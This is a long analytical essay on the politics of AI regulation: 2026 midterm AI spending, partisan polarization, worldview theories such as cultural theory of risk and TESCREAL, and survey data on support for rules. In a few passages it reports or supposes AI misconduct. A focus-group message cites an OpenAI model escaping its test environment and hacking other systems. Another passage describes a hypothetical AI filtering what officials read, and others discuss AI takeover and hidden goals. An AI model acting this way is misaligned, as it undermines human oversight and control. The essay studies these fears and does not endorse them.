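The Democrat won five of these six races, whichever AI group had spent money there, and Public First's candidate lost in Alabama. Stan reports that most Republicans supported by either network lost. Democrats won control of Congress that night, and half of Leading the Future's candidate spending had gone to support Republicans, so its results would have looked bad even if AI had not influenced any votes. Public First nevertheless called the election a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation.

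AI may have contributed to the Democratic wave. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), anger about data centres helped Democrats in key races. To measure that effect, we would need to compare Republicans who took AI money or defended data centres with Republicans in similar districts who did neither.

All the candidates in the New York primary were Democrats, so voters were not choosing between parties, but the two leading candidates both wanted AI safety laws, which makes the result a weak test of support for those laws. Ballot measures are better evidence because voters decide on AI's infrastructure instead of choosing a party. They rejected data centres in 40 of 41 such measures. However, places that hold these votes probably already have organised opposition, and a resident who worries about electricity bills may have no view on licensing frontier models.

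### How opponents provoke each other

Leading the Future made Bores its first target when he was far from leading a crowded field, and Semafor reported that the attack helped his campaign. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), industry groups spent so much to influence the debate that they made AI a more visible issue for voters. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

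Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher sympathetic to the AI safety movement, thinks the movement made a similar mistake. In his account, accelerationists were a loose group of anonymous people on Twitter until safety advocates gave them an enemy by proposing limits on open-weight models. Some put "come and take it" on flags, referring to their computer chips. Ngo also says he knows principled libertarians who had no interest in internet memes but moved towards the accelerationists because both opposed SB 1047.

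Ngo advises asking for less, because a proposal that tries to prevent every conceivable disaster will also threaten people who have little to do with the main danger. He argues that people who expect the danger to come from large laboratories or governments should mostly leave open-weight models alone and accept that their plan won't cover every case. In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025), a talk to effective altruists, he warned that a movement able to influence governments can also do enormous harm. His example was environmentalists who blocked nuclear power and so, in his view, made climate change worse. He told the audience to take his claims at about 80% of their strength.

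Critics reply that people who wanted AI developed as fast as possible would have fought any serious regulation, however politely safety advocates proposed it. Ngo answers that disagreement doesn't automatically become organised opposition. Silicon Valley had quarrelled with Democrats for about a decade before it built a political movement, and its enthusiasm for innovation could have gone into a cause unrelated to AI. He concedes that he has no evidence others could easily check, only impressions from knowing people on both sides.

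The crypto industry built Fairshake without an AI safety movement to provoke it, because it wanted friendlier rules and had the money to campaign for them. AI investors had the same motives and far more at stake. They launched Leading the Future only weeks after the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws, a defeat that would have alarmed them regardless of who caused it. So I think the critics are probably right that a well-funded opposition would have formed anyway. Ngo may still be right about which side some libertarians joined, and about why the industry's allies treat safety advocates as their main enemy even though other groups want stricter laws.

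### Whether partisan campaigning backfires

Safety advocates now disagree about whether to work openly with one party. Some fear that Republicans will turn against AI safety if it becomes a Democratic cause, and that donors who fund partisan groups will lose the other party's trust.

In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (November 30, 2026), garrison argues that backing a popular cause makes a politician look better without making the cause look worse. When Bernie Sanders attacked Flock, a company that makes surveillance cameras, many right-wingers said they disliked him but agreed. Trump retreated on tariffs and on his crackdown in Minneapolis under intense partisan criticism, because the policies were unpopular and the criticism hurt him. Garrison thinks Trump may be the only person who could get frontier AI development paused, and that advocates should therefore make the issue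 as prominent as possible, including among partisan audiences, since many of the largest audiences are partisan. Garrison also supports funding right-wing groups that worry about AI.

These examples show a president backing down from unpopular policies of his own. Getting him to adopt an opponent's policy may be harder. In 2013 about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, but a bill to extend the checks failed in the Senate. Pat Toomey, a Republican who had co-written it, said afterwards that some colleagues hadn't wanted to be seen helping President Obama. In the trade experiments, people also liked the agreement less when the other party supported it.

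*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines how AI regulation could become a partisan issue, drawing on a survey of 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and on debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Both parties could support these laws partly because sponsors relied on academics and avoided linking AI to issues that already divided the parties. Advocates with strong ties to one party, such as civil rights groups or technology executives, can provoke an opposing coalition. Cooperation became harder as lobbying grew more coordinated and mild proposals gave way to stricter rules.

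Only about 2% of the legislators contacted took part, and the case studies covered only laws that passed, so it is hard to tell whether partisan advocates killed other bills. The period studied also came before ChatGPT, when few voters cared about AI, while garrison's argument is about an issue that has become popular and prominent.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) provides more recent evidence from focus groups held in July and August. One message in favour of safety rules worked with conservative and liberal men and women. It began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophes. This suggests that the case for safety rules can appeal to both sides, but it doesn't show how conservatives respond when Sanders makes that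 case.

The two sides may also be thinking of different goals. A campaign to frighten Trump into one decision before he leaves office, such as an emergency pause, might benefit from partisan attacks. A licensing system has to survive changes of government, so it needs some support from whichever party takes power next. I find the worry about backlash more convincing for licensing than for an emergency pause.

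### What an interest can't prove

When someone has a financial or political reason to make an argument, we should rely less on their word. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a bill would ruin startups, and an investor who dislikes the bill tells you that it would. If the investor had a 95% chance of saying so if it were true and a 90% chance if it were false, your estimate should rise only to 51%. If an engineer with nothing at stake told you the same thing, and those chances were 80% and 20%, your estimate should rise to 80%.

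This applies when you have to take the speaker's word for it. If the investor shows you what an audit costs and what a typical startup earns, you can do the sum yourself. The investor may have left something out, but owning shares doesn't change the arithmetic. Similarly, a voter who opposes licensing only because Trump does could still be right about it.

Leading the Future's donors would profit from a weak federal law that overrides state rules, and Anthropic may profit from stricter rules that hamper its competitors. These interests aren't enough to refute either side's arguments, because then both sides would be wrong even on questions where one of them has to be right.

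## Theories that trace these views to one worldview

Money and party loyalty can't explain every opinion about AI. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders share neither a party nor donors, yet both headlined September's Pro-Human Assembly. Some writers think a common outlook underlies such alliances, and a few think even the fiercest opponents in the debate share an outlook with each other.

Theories like these are easy to fit to people's opinions after the fact. Suppose a theorist attributes everything to distrust of power. If a woman fears AI companies but trusts the government, the theorist can say that she wants the government to check the companies. If she fears both, the theory looks right. If she fears neither, the theorist can say that she hasn't noticed how powerful they are. We learn nothing about her from a theory that fits any answer she gives. To be useful, a theory has to rule out some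 pattern of opinion before people are asked for their views.

### One harm with different rulers

The simplest theory is that these views come from distrust of unchecked power. On this view, AI takeover, rule by a few companies and dictatorship are the same harm under different rulers. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, comes close to this position. It ranks takeover by power-seeking AI as the world's most pressing problem, and adds that some of the same dynamics could let the people who control AI seize power instead.

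Large undertakings have always needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Their leaders have to persuade those people that the work is worthwhile, or at least tolerable. A leader with a large enough AI workforce could skip the persuasion. Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to stage coups, has pointed out that such a coup differs little from a takeover by AI itself. In both, people build superhuman AI and it seizes power, either for the small group that controls it or for itself.

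80,000 Hours illustrates the danger with an invented company, Apex AI, which in 2029 builds AI that can do AI research. The US government, fearing China, puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's computer systems. By 2035 its AI drafts most of the council's proposals and filters what the other members read, so its executives don't need to stage a coup. People who had feared only corporate dominance or only the state would have been partly right, because the company gains its power through a government council.

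People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because institutions need human labour. This need for labour protects people even when nobody is steering.

A café sells coffee to people who can pay for it, and most of them get their money from work. Wages make up about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms that keep their human staff lose business to firms that don't. Wages then shrink, so companies have less reason to make what people want. A state that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to give its citizens a say. The companies that profit from these changes can spend the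 money on lobbying, which makes it harder to pass laws that protect workers.

In the milder version, people grow richer while controlling less and less of the economy. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Making every AI system do what its designers intend wouldn't prevent either outcome, because the designers face the same competitive pressure as everyone else.

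Kulveit and colleagues move quickly from the loss of economic value to the loss of political power. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. They could answer that retired people live among workers whom the state still needs and who expect to grow old themselves. No society has given everyone a vote when almost nobody's labour mattered, so there is no historical case that could settle the question.

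These outcomes might all involve what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls domination. His book *Republicanism* (1997) defines freedom as non-domination, which means that a person is free when nobody has the power to interfere in their choices at will. A slave whose kindly master never gives an order suffers no interference but still isn't free, because the master could change his mind. Pettit applies this to governments as well as to private masters such as employers. By the same reasoning, a benevolent AI ruler would dominate people, just as a generous monopolist or a popular dictator would. That explains why someone might oppose handing authority to AI even if they were certain it would go well.

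Pettit holds that only an agent, not a system or network, can dominate people. In gradual disempowerment there may be no such agent, only competition that executives can't resist any more than anyone else can. A person who hates being at a ruler's mercy and a person who wants humanity to keep its influence will both oppose dictators, but they may disagree about a market that nobody controls.

If people's views come from distrust of unchecked power, their fear should depend on the checks and not on who holds the power. The same person should object to Altman, Hegseth or a benevolent machine holding power without accountability, and should worry less when courts or rivals can overrule them. Pew's figures on trust in the government to regulate AI don't fit this prediction well. Republicans became more trusting and Democrats less so after Trump replaced Biden, though it's hard to argue that the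 checks on the president had grown stronger.

Disagreement about laws is weaker evidence against the theory, because reducing one danger can increase another. 80,000 Hours notes that a sole AI developer would have no rivals pushing it to skimp on safety, so concentrating power in the hands of a few people might make AI takeover less likely. Government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials. Some measures help prevent both AI takeover and human power grabs, such as audits that search an AI system for hidden goals, whether those goals arose in training or someone planted them.

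Evidence could refute the claim that people fear AI because they value freedom as Pettit defines it, although no survey could refute his account of what freedom is. Some of the people who most fear an AI takeover don't easily fit the claim.

### Competition and central control

In an essay from a series on otherness and control in the age of advanced AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses Scott Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch". Alexander's essay uses the name of a god who demanded child sacrifice to stand for competition that nobody controls. Whenever giving up something good brings more power, competitors who give it up beat those who don't. As a small example, an AI laboratory might skip a safety test to release its model first. Alexander admits that the trade-off is very hard, because an authority strong enough to end such competition could turn into another Stalin. He still wants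 a "Gardener over the entire universe" who would tend it according to human values.

The other is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He thinks someone may have to use AI for one drastic act that stops everyone else from building AI that destroys the world. As a rough measure of the power this would take, he gives the example of burning all the world's AI chips, though he says he doesn't advocate it. Carlsmith asks what else a person could do with that much power.

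Carlsmith reads Yudkowsky as thinking that capable agents seek power by default, and that the disaster is one with the wrong values winning. On this view, a dangerous AI is bad because of its values, not because it seeks power. If that reading is right, Yudkowsky's fear of AI takeover doesn't come mainly from distrust of unchecked power. Carlsmith shares much of the fear, but thinks people should be as suspicious of their own wish for control as they are of an AI's. He points to the lessons behind checks and balances, individual rights and open societies, which are easy to forget when we picture the future as a contest between rational agents.

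Alexander's trade-off suggests another theory, that people may differ mainly in whether they trust processes that nobody controls, such as markets and evolution, or want someone to be in control.

The economist Thomas Sowell proposed something similar in *A Conflict of Visions* (1987). In what he calls the constrained vision, people are permanently selfish and ignorant, so no expert knows enough to redesign society. The best we can do is accept trade-offs and rely on markets, traditions and laws that have developed over time. In the unconstrained vision, reason and goodwill can solve social problems, and the wisest people should lead the way. Sowell thought these visions explain why the same people keep taking opposite sides on questions as different as criminal justice and military spending.

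Sowell's constrained vision can support opposite policies on AI, because both sides can start from the limits of human knowledge. Adam Thierer argues that regulators can't foresee what a technology will do, so they should leave inventors alone. Religious conservatives argue that engineers don't understand human nature well enough to remake it, so the law should restrain them. Sowell also allowed for hybrid visions, including Marxism. That is reasonable, but it gives his theory another way to accommodate cases that don't fit.

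Virginia Postrel's *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998) better predicts alliances. Postrel divides people into dynamists, who welcome open-ended trial and error, and stasists, who don't. Stasists include reactionaries, who want to protect a stable way of life, and technocrats, who accept change as long as experts manage it. Postrel expected right-wing traditionalists and left-wing critics of technology to end up on the same side, as Bannon and Sanders have.

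Some enthusiasts go further and claim that radical technological development overrides the left–right axis and every other dispute about values. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* traces the history of this "up wing" thought, opposes it, and calls it highly influential in Big Tech and the US government. But the government also controls chip exports, so its policy is dynamist only at home.

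If trust in uncontrolled processes explains opinions on AI, people who would let patients try unapproved drugs and let builders ignore zoning plans should also want to leave AI developers alone. The libertarians who want strict rules on frontier AI are the clearest counterexample, because they trust markets almost everywhere else.

A defender could reply that these libertarians distrust a different uncontrolled process, the training that produces minds nobody designed. That may well be true, but it lets the theorist decide, after hearing someone's opinion, whether the relevant process is the market or AI training. A fair test would measure trust in each separately, using questions that don't mention AI regulation, and predict people's views on regulation from the answers.

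Many people also fear both sides of Alexander's trade-off between competition and control. Kulveit and colleagues think unrestrained competition could disempower everyone, but they don't ask for a gardener to control it, and they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping this disempowerment. The conflict between competition and control may lie more within individual people than between two camps.

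### Fears that protect a way of life

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that people choose their fears to suit the society they want. *Risk and Culture* (1982) gives the example of the Lele, a people in what was then Zaire. The Lele suffered from many serious tropical diseases but worried most about lightning, infertility and bronchitis. They blamed these misfortunes on wrongdoing, often by powerful elders, so choosing which dangers to stress also let them choose whom to blame.

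The cultural theory of risk, which grew out of this work, holds that modern people do the same. It sorts ways of life along two axes Douglas had developed earlier. "Group" is how tightly a person belongs to a community with a clear boundary. "Grid" is how much rules and rank limit what the person may do. A soldier is high on both, and a freelance trader is low on both.

Each combination produces a type with its own idea of a good society. The last two columns of the table apply the theory to AI.

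| Type | Group | Grid | Preferred society | What should alarm them about AI | Likely demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchist | High | High | Everyone has a place, and qualified people are in charge | AI that escapes lawful authority, or dangerous models that anyone can use | Licensing and official tests |
| Egalitarian | High | Low | Equals decide together | Companies gaining power, and software that treats people unequally | Antitrust, public control, bans |
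| Individualist | Low | Low | People compete and bargain freely | Officials who use AI risk as an excuse to take charge | Little new law, limits on government |
| Fatalist | Low | High | None they expect to bring about | Whatever happens to come | None |

Later writers illustrated how each type sees nature using a ball on a surface. Individualists see the ball in a deep bowl, where it will roll back even after a hard push. Egalitarians see it balanced on an upturned bowl, where the slightest push could be a disaster. Hierarchists see it in a shallow dip, where it stays safe as long as experts keep the pushes small. Fatalists see it on a flat table, where it could roll anywhere.

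People's values may help determine how dangerous they expect AI to be. If so, an individualist would tend to put the chance of catastrophe close to zero, and an egalitarian would put it much higher, before either had read any research. This would complicate the finding by Koçak, Puranam and Truong that values seldom explain disagreements about existential risk, because the values of the podcast guests they studied could have shaped the guests' beliefs about cause and effect.

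Cultural theory and the theory about unchecked power lead to different predictions about how fear of companies relates to fear of the state. If people dislike all unchecked power, the two fears should rise together. If they are defending a way of life, egalitarians should fear companies more and individualists should fear the state more. Across the whole population, the two fears could then be unrelated, or people who fear one more could even fear the other less. The Cato Institute and AI Now fit cultural theory's prediction, but both are organisations with a philosophy to defend, and Converse would warn against expecting the same of voters.

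Pope Leo XIV fits the theory less well. He leads one of the world's oldest hierarchies, yet he complains about bias and corporate control, which are concerns the theory associates with egalitarians. The AI industry insiders who, according to Dean Ball, think machine rule is inevitable are also hard to place. They sound like fatalists, but fatalists in the theory are isolated people with few choices, and these engineers have some of the best-paid jobs in the world.

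AI takeover is the biggest difficulty for the theory, because every type could have a reason to fear it. A hierarchist could see it as extreme insubordination, an egalitarian as the result of corporate greed and an individualist as the end of freedom. A theorist who learns someone's type only after hearing their fears can always find a way to connect the two. Researchers have turned the two axes into survey questions that don't mention AI, so they can measure a person's type first and then test whether it predicts their fears.

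### Boosters and doomsayers as one family

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think the loudest voices on opposing sides of the AI debate belong to one family of ideologies. They call it TESCREAL, after transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to go beyond human limits, and Extropians and cosmists hope to spread the resulting minds through space. Singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence to transform the world. Rationalists, a community founded by Yudkowsky, try to improve human reasoning. Longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the distant future.

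In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres writes that members of these overlapping movements dreamed of abundance, immortality and trillions of people living among the stars. They saw artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly everything people can, as the quickest way there. As AGI came closer, some began to worry that it would kill everyone and destroy that future. Accelerationists think this is unlikely and doomers think it is close to certain, but Torres argues that both still want the same paradise.

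Good historical evidence supports part of this, since the same people appear repeatedly. Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky were active in the early Extropian movement, and Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Marc Andreessen described himself on Twitter as a "TESCREAList", though he probably enjoyed adopting a label meant as an insult.

Gebru and Torres also trace the ideology's values to eugenics, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), published on the website of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. That history may be a reason to look for prejudice in AGI projects, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Jaiswal quotes the pair's description of utopia and apocalypse as "two sides of the same coin" and reports their concession that not everyone trying to build AGI shares the ideology.

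A more suspicious version is that the story is a sales pitch. Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, asks whether billionaires use the prospect of salvation or doom to seize natural resources and consolidate power. This explanation is about interests, so it could hold even if no executive believed the ideology. Torres thinks profit and sincere belief both matter.

The people Torres describes have objected strongly. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in a magazine with links to effective altruism, Brennan accepts that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share some unusual assumptions. Both think that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats as a medieval peasant might see them. The peasant would correctly notice that both parties believe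 in elections and the right to criticise rulers, but couldn't predict from those shared beliefs how either would vote on a tax bill.

Brennan says Torres confuses the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live forever. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, has joked that he has never met a cosmist. Other critics, including the transhumanist James Hughes, say some of the seven philosophies contradict each other.

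Torres's article defines a TESCREAList in two ways, which makes the theory harder to test. At first the term means someone who endorses most or all of the bundle. Later it means anyone linked to more than one of the ideologies, which could include a person who donates to malaria charities and reads LessWrong. With the first definition, we can find out how many worried researchers hold the beliefs. But the second classifies people by their acquaintances, so almost nobody in Silicon Valley could be a counterexample.

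The thesis implies a testable prediction about motives. Torres argues that longtermists see the loss of trillions of future people as the greatest tragedy of an AI apocalypse, far worse than eight billion deaths. If that loss drives the fear of AI, people who care only about the living should be much less afraid. But they also have reason to worry, since a 1% chance of killing everyone alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Most of the Americans in Politico's poll also took the risk of extinction seriously, and presumably few of them had heard of Extropianism.

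Torres, who rejects the whole ideology, is also a counterexample. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research that might be permanent, which is much the same policy the doomers want. Andreessen shares many of the doomers' assumptions but wants the opposite. TESCREAL may help explain why people founded AGI companies, but it is a poor guide to the laws people want.

### Stories about an inevitable future

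Ideas can also spread as stories. Sheila Jasanoff uses the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a vision of a desirable future that a society shares, builds into its institutions and expects technology to deliver. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) uses this idea to compare accelerationists with people who fear existential risk and with critical scholars who focus on present harms.

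They chose one text for each group: *The Problem* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of Gebru's institute. They examined how each text describes the future to hope for or dread, the winners and losers, what to expect from science, and how much room there is for human choice.

The three texts differ on nearly everything, including who should hold power. The institute wants governments to coordinate a halt, Andreessen wants entrepreneurs to be free to build, and Gebru's institute wants marginalised communities to decide, including the right to refuse a technology. But Oldenburg and Papyshev find the same determinism in all three. Each text presents the future as more or less fixed unless people quickly adopt the proposed remedy.

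That resemblance may arise more because the texts are manifestos than because they are about AI. People write manifestos to demand action, so nearly all manifestos predict something bad if readers do nothing. Such a warning isn't fatalistic, just as a doctor isn't a fatalist for saying an infection will kill the patient without antibiotics. To show that determinism is special to the AI debate, researchers would need to compare these texts with manifestos on other subjects, and with calmer writing by the same groups.

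The study also can't show how many stories there are, because Oldenburg and Papyshev chose the three groups in advance, by the risks each one stresses. They say that three texts can't represent the whole debate. Populists, unions and churches are missing. Gebru's institute also explicitly rejects the idea that AI's path is inevitable, so the researchers have to find determinism in the institute's belief that AI will reproduce existing inequality unless people resist. If both asserting and denying inevitability count as determinism, the label seems to fit any AI manifesto.

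They also see determinism in existing laws. President Biden's 2023 order on AI placed duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, which they read as assuming that more computing power always means more danger. They would prefer regulators to watch how systems behave in use and adjust the rules. That is sensible advice for hiring software. But a threshold can also be an easy way to decide whom to inspect, and officials can adopt one without believing that the future is fixed. The study doesn't show how such stories reach policymakers and leaves that question to future research.

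Earlier research found that governments in China, the United States, France and Germany all described AI as inevitable. Yet those countries regulate AI very differently. This shared narrative can't explain the differences, but it may explain why none of the four seriously considers doing without AI.

### If the state took over the laboratories

Researchers could distinguish between several of these theories with one survey question. They could ask people whether they would feel more or less safe if an elected government took over every AI laboratory in the country from private companies and merged them into one agency that no court or outside auditor could overrule.

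| Theory | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Distrust of unchecked power | People who feared the companies are still afraid, whichever party governs |
| Trust in uncontrolled processes | People who distrust competition feel safer, and people who trust it feel less safe |
| Cultural theory of risk | Hierarchists feel safer, individualists feel less safe, and egalitarians still object to rule by officials |
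| TESCREAL | No clear prediction |
| Shared stories | No clear prediction |

Researchers could then tell half of the respondents that courts, auditors and the opposition party could all overrule the agency. If people fear unchecked power, this should reassure nearly everyone, including those who dislike the governing party. If cultural theory is right, individualists should stay worried, because nobody would be free to compete with a state monopoly, even a well-audited one.

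## What surveys show about a common worldview

Researchers cannot observe a worldview directly, so they ask people about many separate things and look for a pattern in the answers. If people who fear AI takeover also tend to fear AI companies and the state, one outlook may explain all three fears. Seven surveys published between 2022 and 2026 help test this, although they were mostly designed to answer other questions.

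### Latent factors

Survey researchers infer a latent factor, a hidden trait that would explain why certain answers rise and fall together, much as a doctor who often sees fever, cough and aching muscles together suspects an infection before any test confirms it. Correlation measures how closely two answers move together, on the same scale from 0 to 1 as Converse's coefficients, and is negative when one rises as the other falls. If a factor correlates at 0.7 with each of two answers, and nothing else connects the answers, they will correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

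Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, describe a survey from May 2024 in which 1,330 American adults rated how much eight possible results of AI worried them. The answers form a scale with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87. Alpha is a common measure of how well a set of questions hangs together, and researchers usually regard a value that high as good. For k questions whose answers correlate at r on average, the formula is:

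alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With eight questions and an alpha of 0.87, the average correlation between two questions is 0.87 / (8 − 7 × 0.87), or about 0.46. So people who worried more about one of these things tended to worry more about the others. If all 28 pairs of worries correlated equally, one factor would account for about 52% of the variance in people's answers.

The eight worries were:

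- a robot recommending your cancer treatment
- losing a satisfying job to AI
- faked photos and audio in an election
- scams that trick people out of personal information
- predictive software leading police to over-police some communities
- small children preferring robots to people
- robots becoming conscious
- robots caring for the elderly

None of the eight questions concerns the power of AI companies. The one about over-policing comes closest to government abuse of power, and the one about conscious robots comes closest to AI takeover, though a robot could be conscious without seeking power. Even if one factor explained all eight answers, that would show only that people who have one worry about AI tend to have others, not whether worries about power are related in the same way.

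### Why a high alpha doesn't prove a single factor

Alpha depends on the average correlation, and very different patterns can have the same average. Suppose the eight worries fell into two groups of four, with correlations of 0.80 inside each group and 0.20 between the groups. There are 12 pairs inside the groups and 16 between them, so the average is (12 × 0.80 + 16 × 0.20) / 28, again about 0.46.

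| | All pairs equal | Two groups of four |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Alpha | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Variance carried by the strongest component | 52% | 53% |
| Variance carried by the second component | 7% | 33% |

In the second case there are clearly two kinds of worry, but readers can't tell that from alpha or the strongest component. Alpha also rises as researchers add questions, so 27 questions with an average correlation of just 0.20 would have an alpha of 0.87 too.

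A factor analysis, which estimates how many underlying factors explain people's answers, could distinguish the two cases. Palm and colleagues reported one only for a different scale, which asked whether AI would be good or bad for jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life. They found a single factor, which is unsurprising because anyone with a good general impression of AI will probably rate it well on all five.

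### Anxiety and answering habits

A single factor could also be general anxiety, which a survey could help detect by asking about an unrelated danger, such as earthquakes. Suppose fear of AI takeover and fear of corporate dominance correlate at 0.46, and each correlates at 0.60 with fear of earthquakes. Among people who fear earthquakes equally, the correlation between the two AI fears is (0.46 − 0.60²) / (1 − 0.60²), or about 0.16. If each correlated with fear of earthquakes at 0.20 instead, the correlation would still be about 0.44, and general anxiety would explain very little of it.

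A habit of agreeing with every statement can also produce what looks like a factor. A survey in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) allows a rough check for this habit. In mid-2023, 1,099 American adults rated how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, that they supported government regulation to slow AI down, and then that they opposed it. A consistent person's two answers should add up to 8. The averages were 4.90 for support and 3.40 for opposition, a total of 8.30, so people agreed slightly more than they would have if their answers were consistent. The excess is small, but an average can hide some people who agreed with both statements and others who rejected both.

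When researchers include statements that point in opposite directions, much of the effect of people's habit of agreeing cancels out. But all four statements in the same survey's measure of perceived risk described AI as harmful, so this habit could make those answers look more closely connected than they are.

People may also differ in how readily they choose the strongest answer available. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyses a German telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023. It estimates that 50% of those who strongly agreed that AI would produce work indistinguishable from a human's also strongly feared that AI would become uncontrollable. The share was 26% among people who only somewhat agreed or somewhat disagreed, and 44% among those who strongly disagreed. Perhaps people who think little of AI's abilities fear it for other reasons,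 but we'd also expect this pattern if some people say "strongly" to everything.

### Do broad values predict support for regulation?

Researchers can also measure people's outlook with questions that don't mention AI. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) did this in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, which surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021, well before ChatGPT. They used four questions to measure each of four values: individualism and egalitarianism (both from the cultural theory of risk), general risk aversion, and scepticism about technology.

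The researchers then compared two versions of a statistical model. The first used factors such as age, income, political orientation and how much people expected to benefit, with no direct influence from the four values. It explained 8.4% of the variance in support for government regulation of AI. The second added the values' direct influence and explained 20.1%. Values evidently matter, but about 80% of the variance remained unexplained.

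The four values are also not a single worldview. The increase from 8.4% to 20.1% combines all four, and one of them, the view of technology, is close to the opinion it helps to predict. The questions on technology included whether it had become dangerous and unmanageable, and people who thought so would probably have distinctive views about regulating AI.

One of those questions asked whether new technologies are more about profit than about improving lives. Answers to it and to the question about unmanageable technology fitted a single scale reasonably well, so suspicion of companies' motives and fear of losing control seem to go together. But all four statements on the scale criticised technology, so the pattern could also arise because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given.

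The values didn't always have the effects that cultural theory predicts. Egalitarians tended to support the use of AI more than others did, perhaps because they hoped automated decisions would be fairer. In the same model, more cautious people also tended to view AI more favourably. This is some evidence against the idea that fear of AI is just general anxiety, though the questions on caution covered everyday risks, not disasters.

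Conservatives expected less benefit from AI than liberals did and were warier of using it, yet they were also less supportive of government regulation. A conservative can easily distrust both a new technology and the officials who would control it, so wariness of AI alone may not predict whether someone supports regulating it.

### British attitudes depend on who uses the AI

*BSA 42* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the British Social Attitudes report, places people on two scales. The left–right scale covers economic views, including whether big business benefits its owners at workers' expense. The libertarian–authoritarian scale covers matters such as respect for authority and how harshly courts should punish criminals. A "libertarian" on this scale therefore has liberal social views, and may well want high taxes and strict business regulation.

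People rated the benefit of each of eight uses of AI and their concern about it. Subtracting concern from benefit gives a net score between −3 and +3. The table compares the top and bottom thirds of people on each scale.

| Use of AI | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Deciding who is eligible for welfare | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
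| Judging whether a borrower will repay | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Detecting cancer risk | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

Authoritarians are much more favourable than libertarians to police facial recognition, but less favourable to driverless cars. There is little disagreement about cancer scans. If people differed only in how much they liked AI, one group would be more favourable to every use. So at least part of what looks like an attitude to AI is an attitude to the police or the welfare system.

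Sippy and colleagues also found that the scales measuring suspicion of business and attitude to authority each helped to predict opinions on welfare decisions and facial recognition, even after accounting for the other scale and for people's age, income, education, ethnicity and digital skills. But all these factors together explained only 16% of the variance in opinions on facial recognition and 1% in opinions on mental health chatbots.

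People on the left and right also had different reasons. On the left, 63% worried that facial recognition would lead to false accusations, compared with 45% on the right. On AI in welfare decisions, 23% of the left and 8% of the right worried about discrimination.

These differences are much smaller when the subject is regulation. Laws and regulations would make 76% of people on the left and 70% on the right more comfortable with AI, along with 77% of libertarians and 67% of authoritarians. However, the question was about comfort, not support for a law. Someone might feel reassured by a law but still think it costs too much, or want strict laws but remain uncomfortable with AI whatever Parliament does.

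Income and digital skills were better predictors than ideology of whether people said that laws would reassure them. People with higher incomes or stronger digital skills were more likely to say so. Perhaps poorer people expect laws to protect them less, though the survey didn't test that explanation.

### Perceived risk in seven countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.28, and every country's average was above the midpoint, from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China.

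People who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than people who saw it mainly as an opportunity, after the researchers accounted for factors such as country, age, education and trust. Ideology made very little difference. People on the left scored 0.09 above the centre and people on the right 0.04 below it, and both gaps could be due to chance. Education and income mattered about as much as perceived risk, and the model explained only 15% of the variance in scores.

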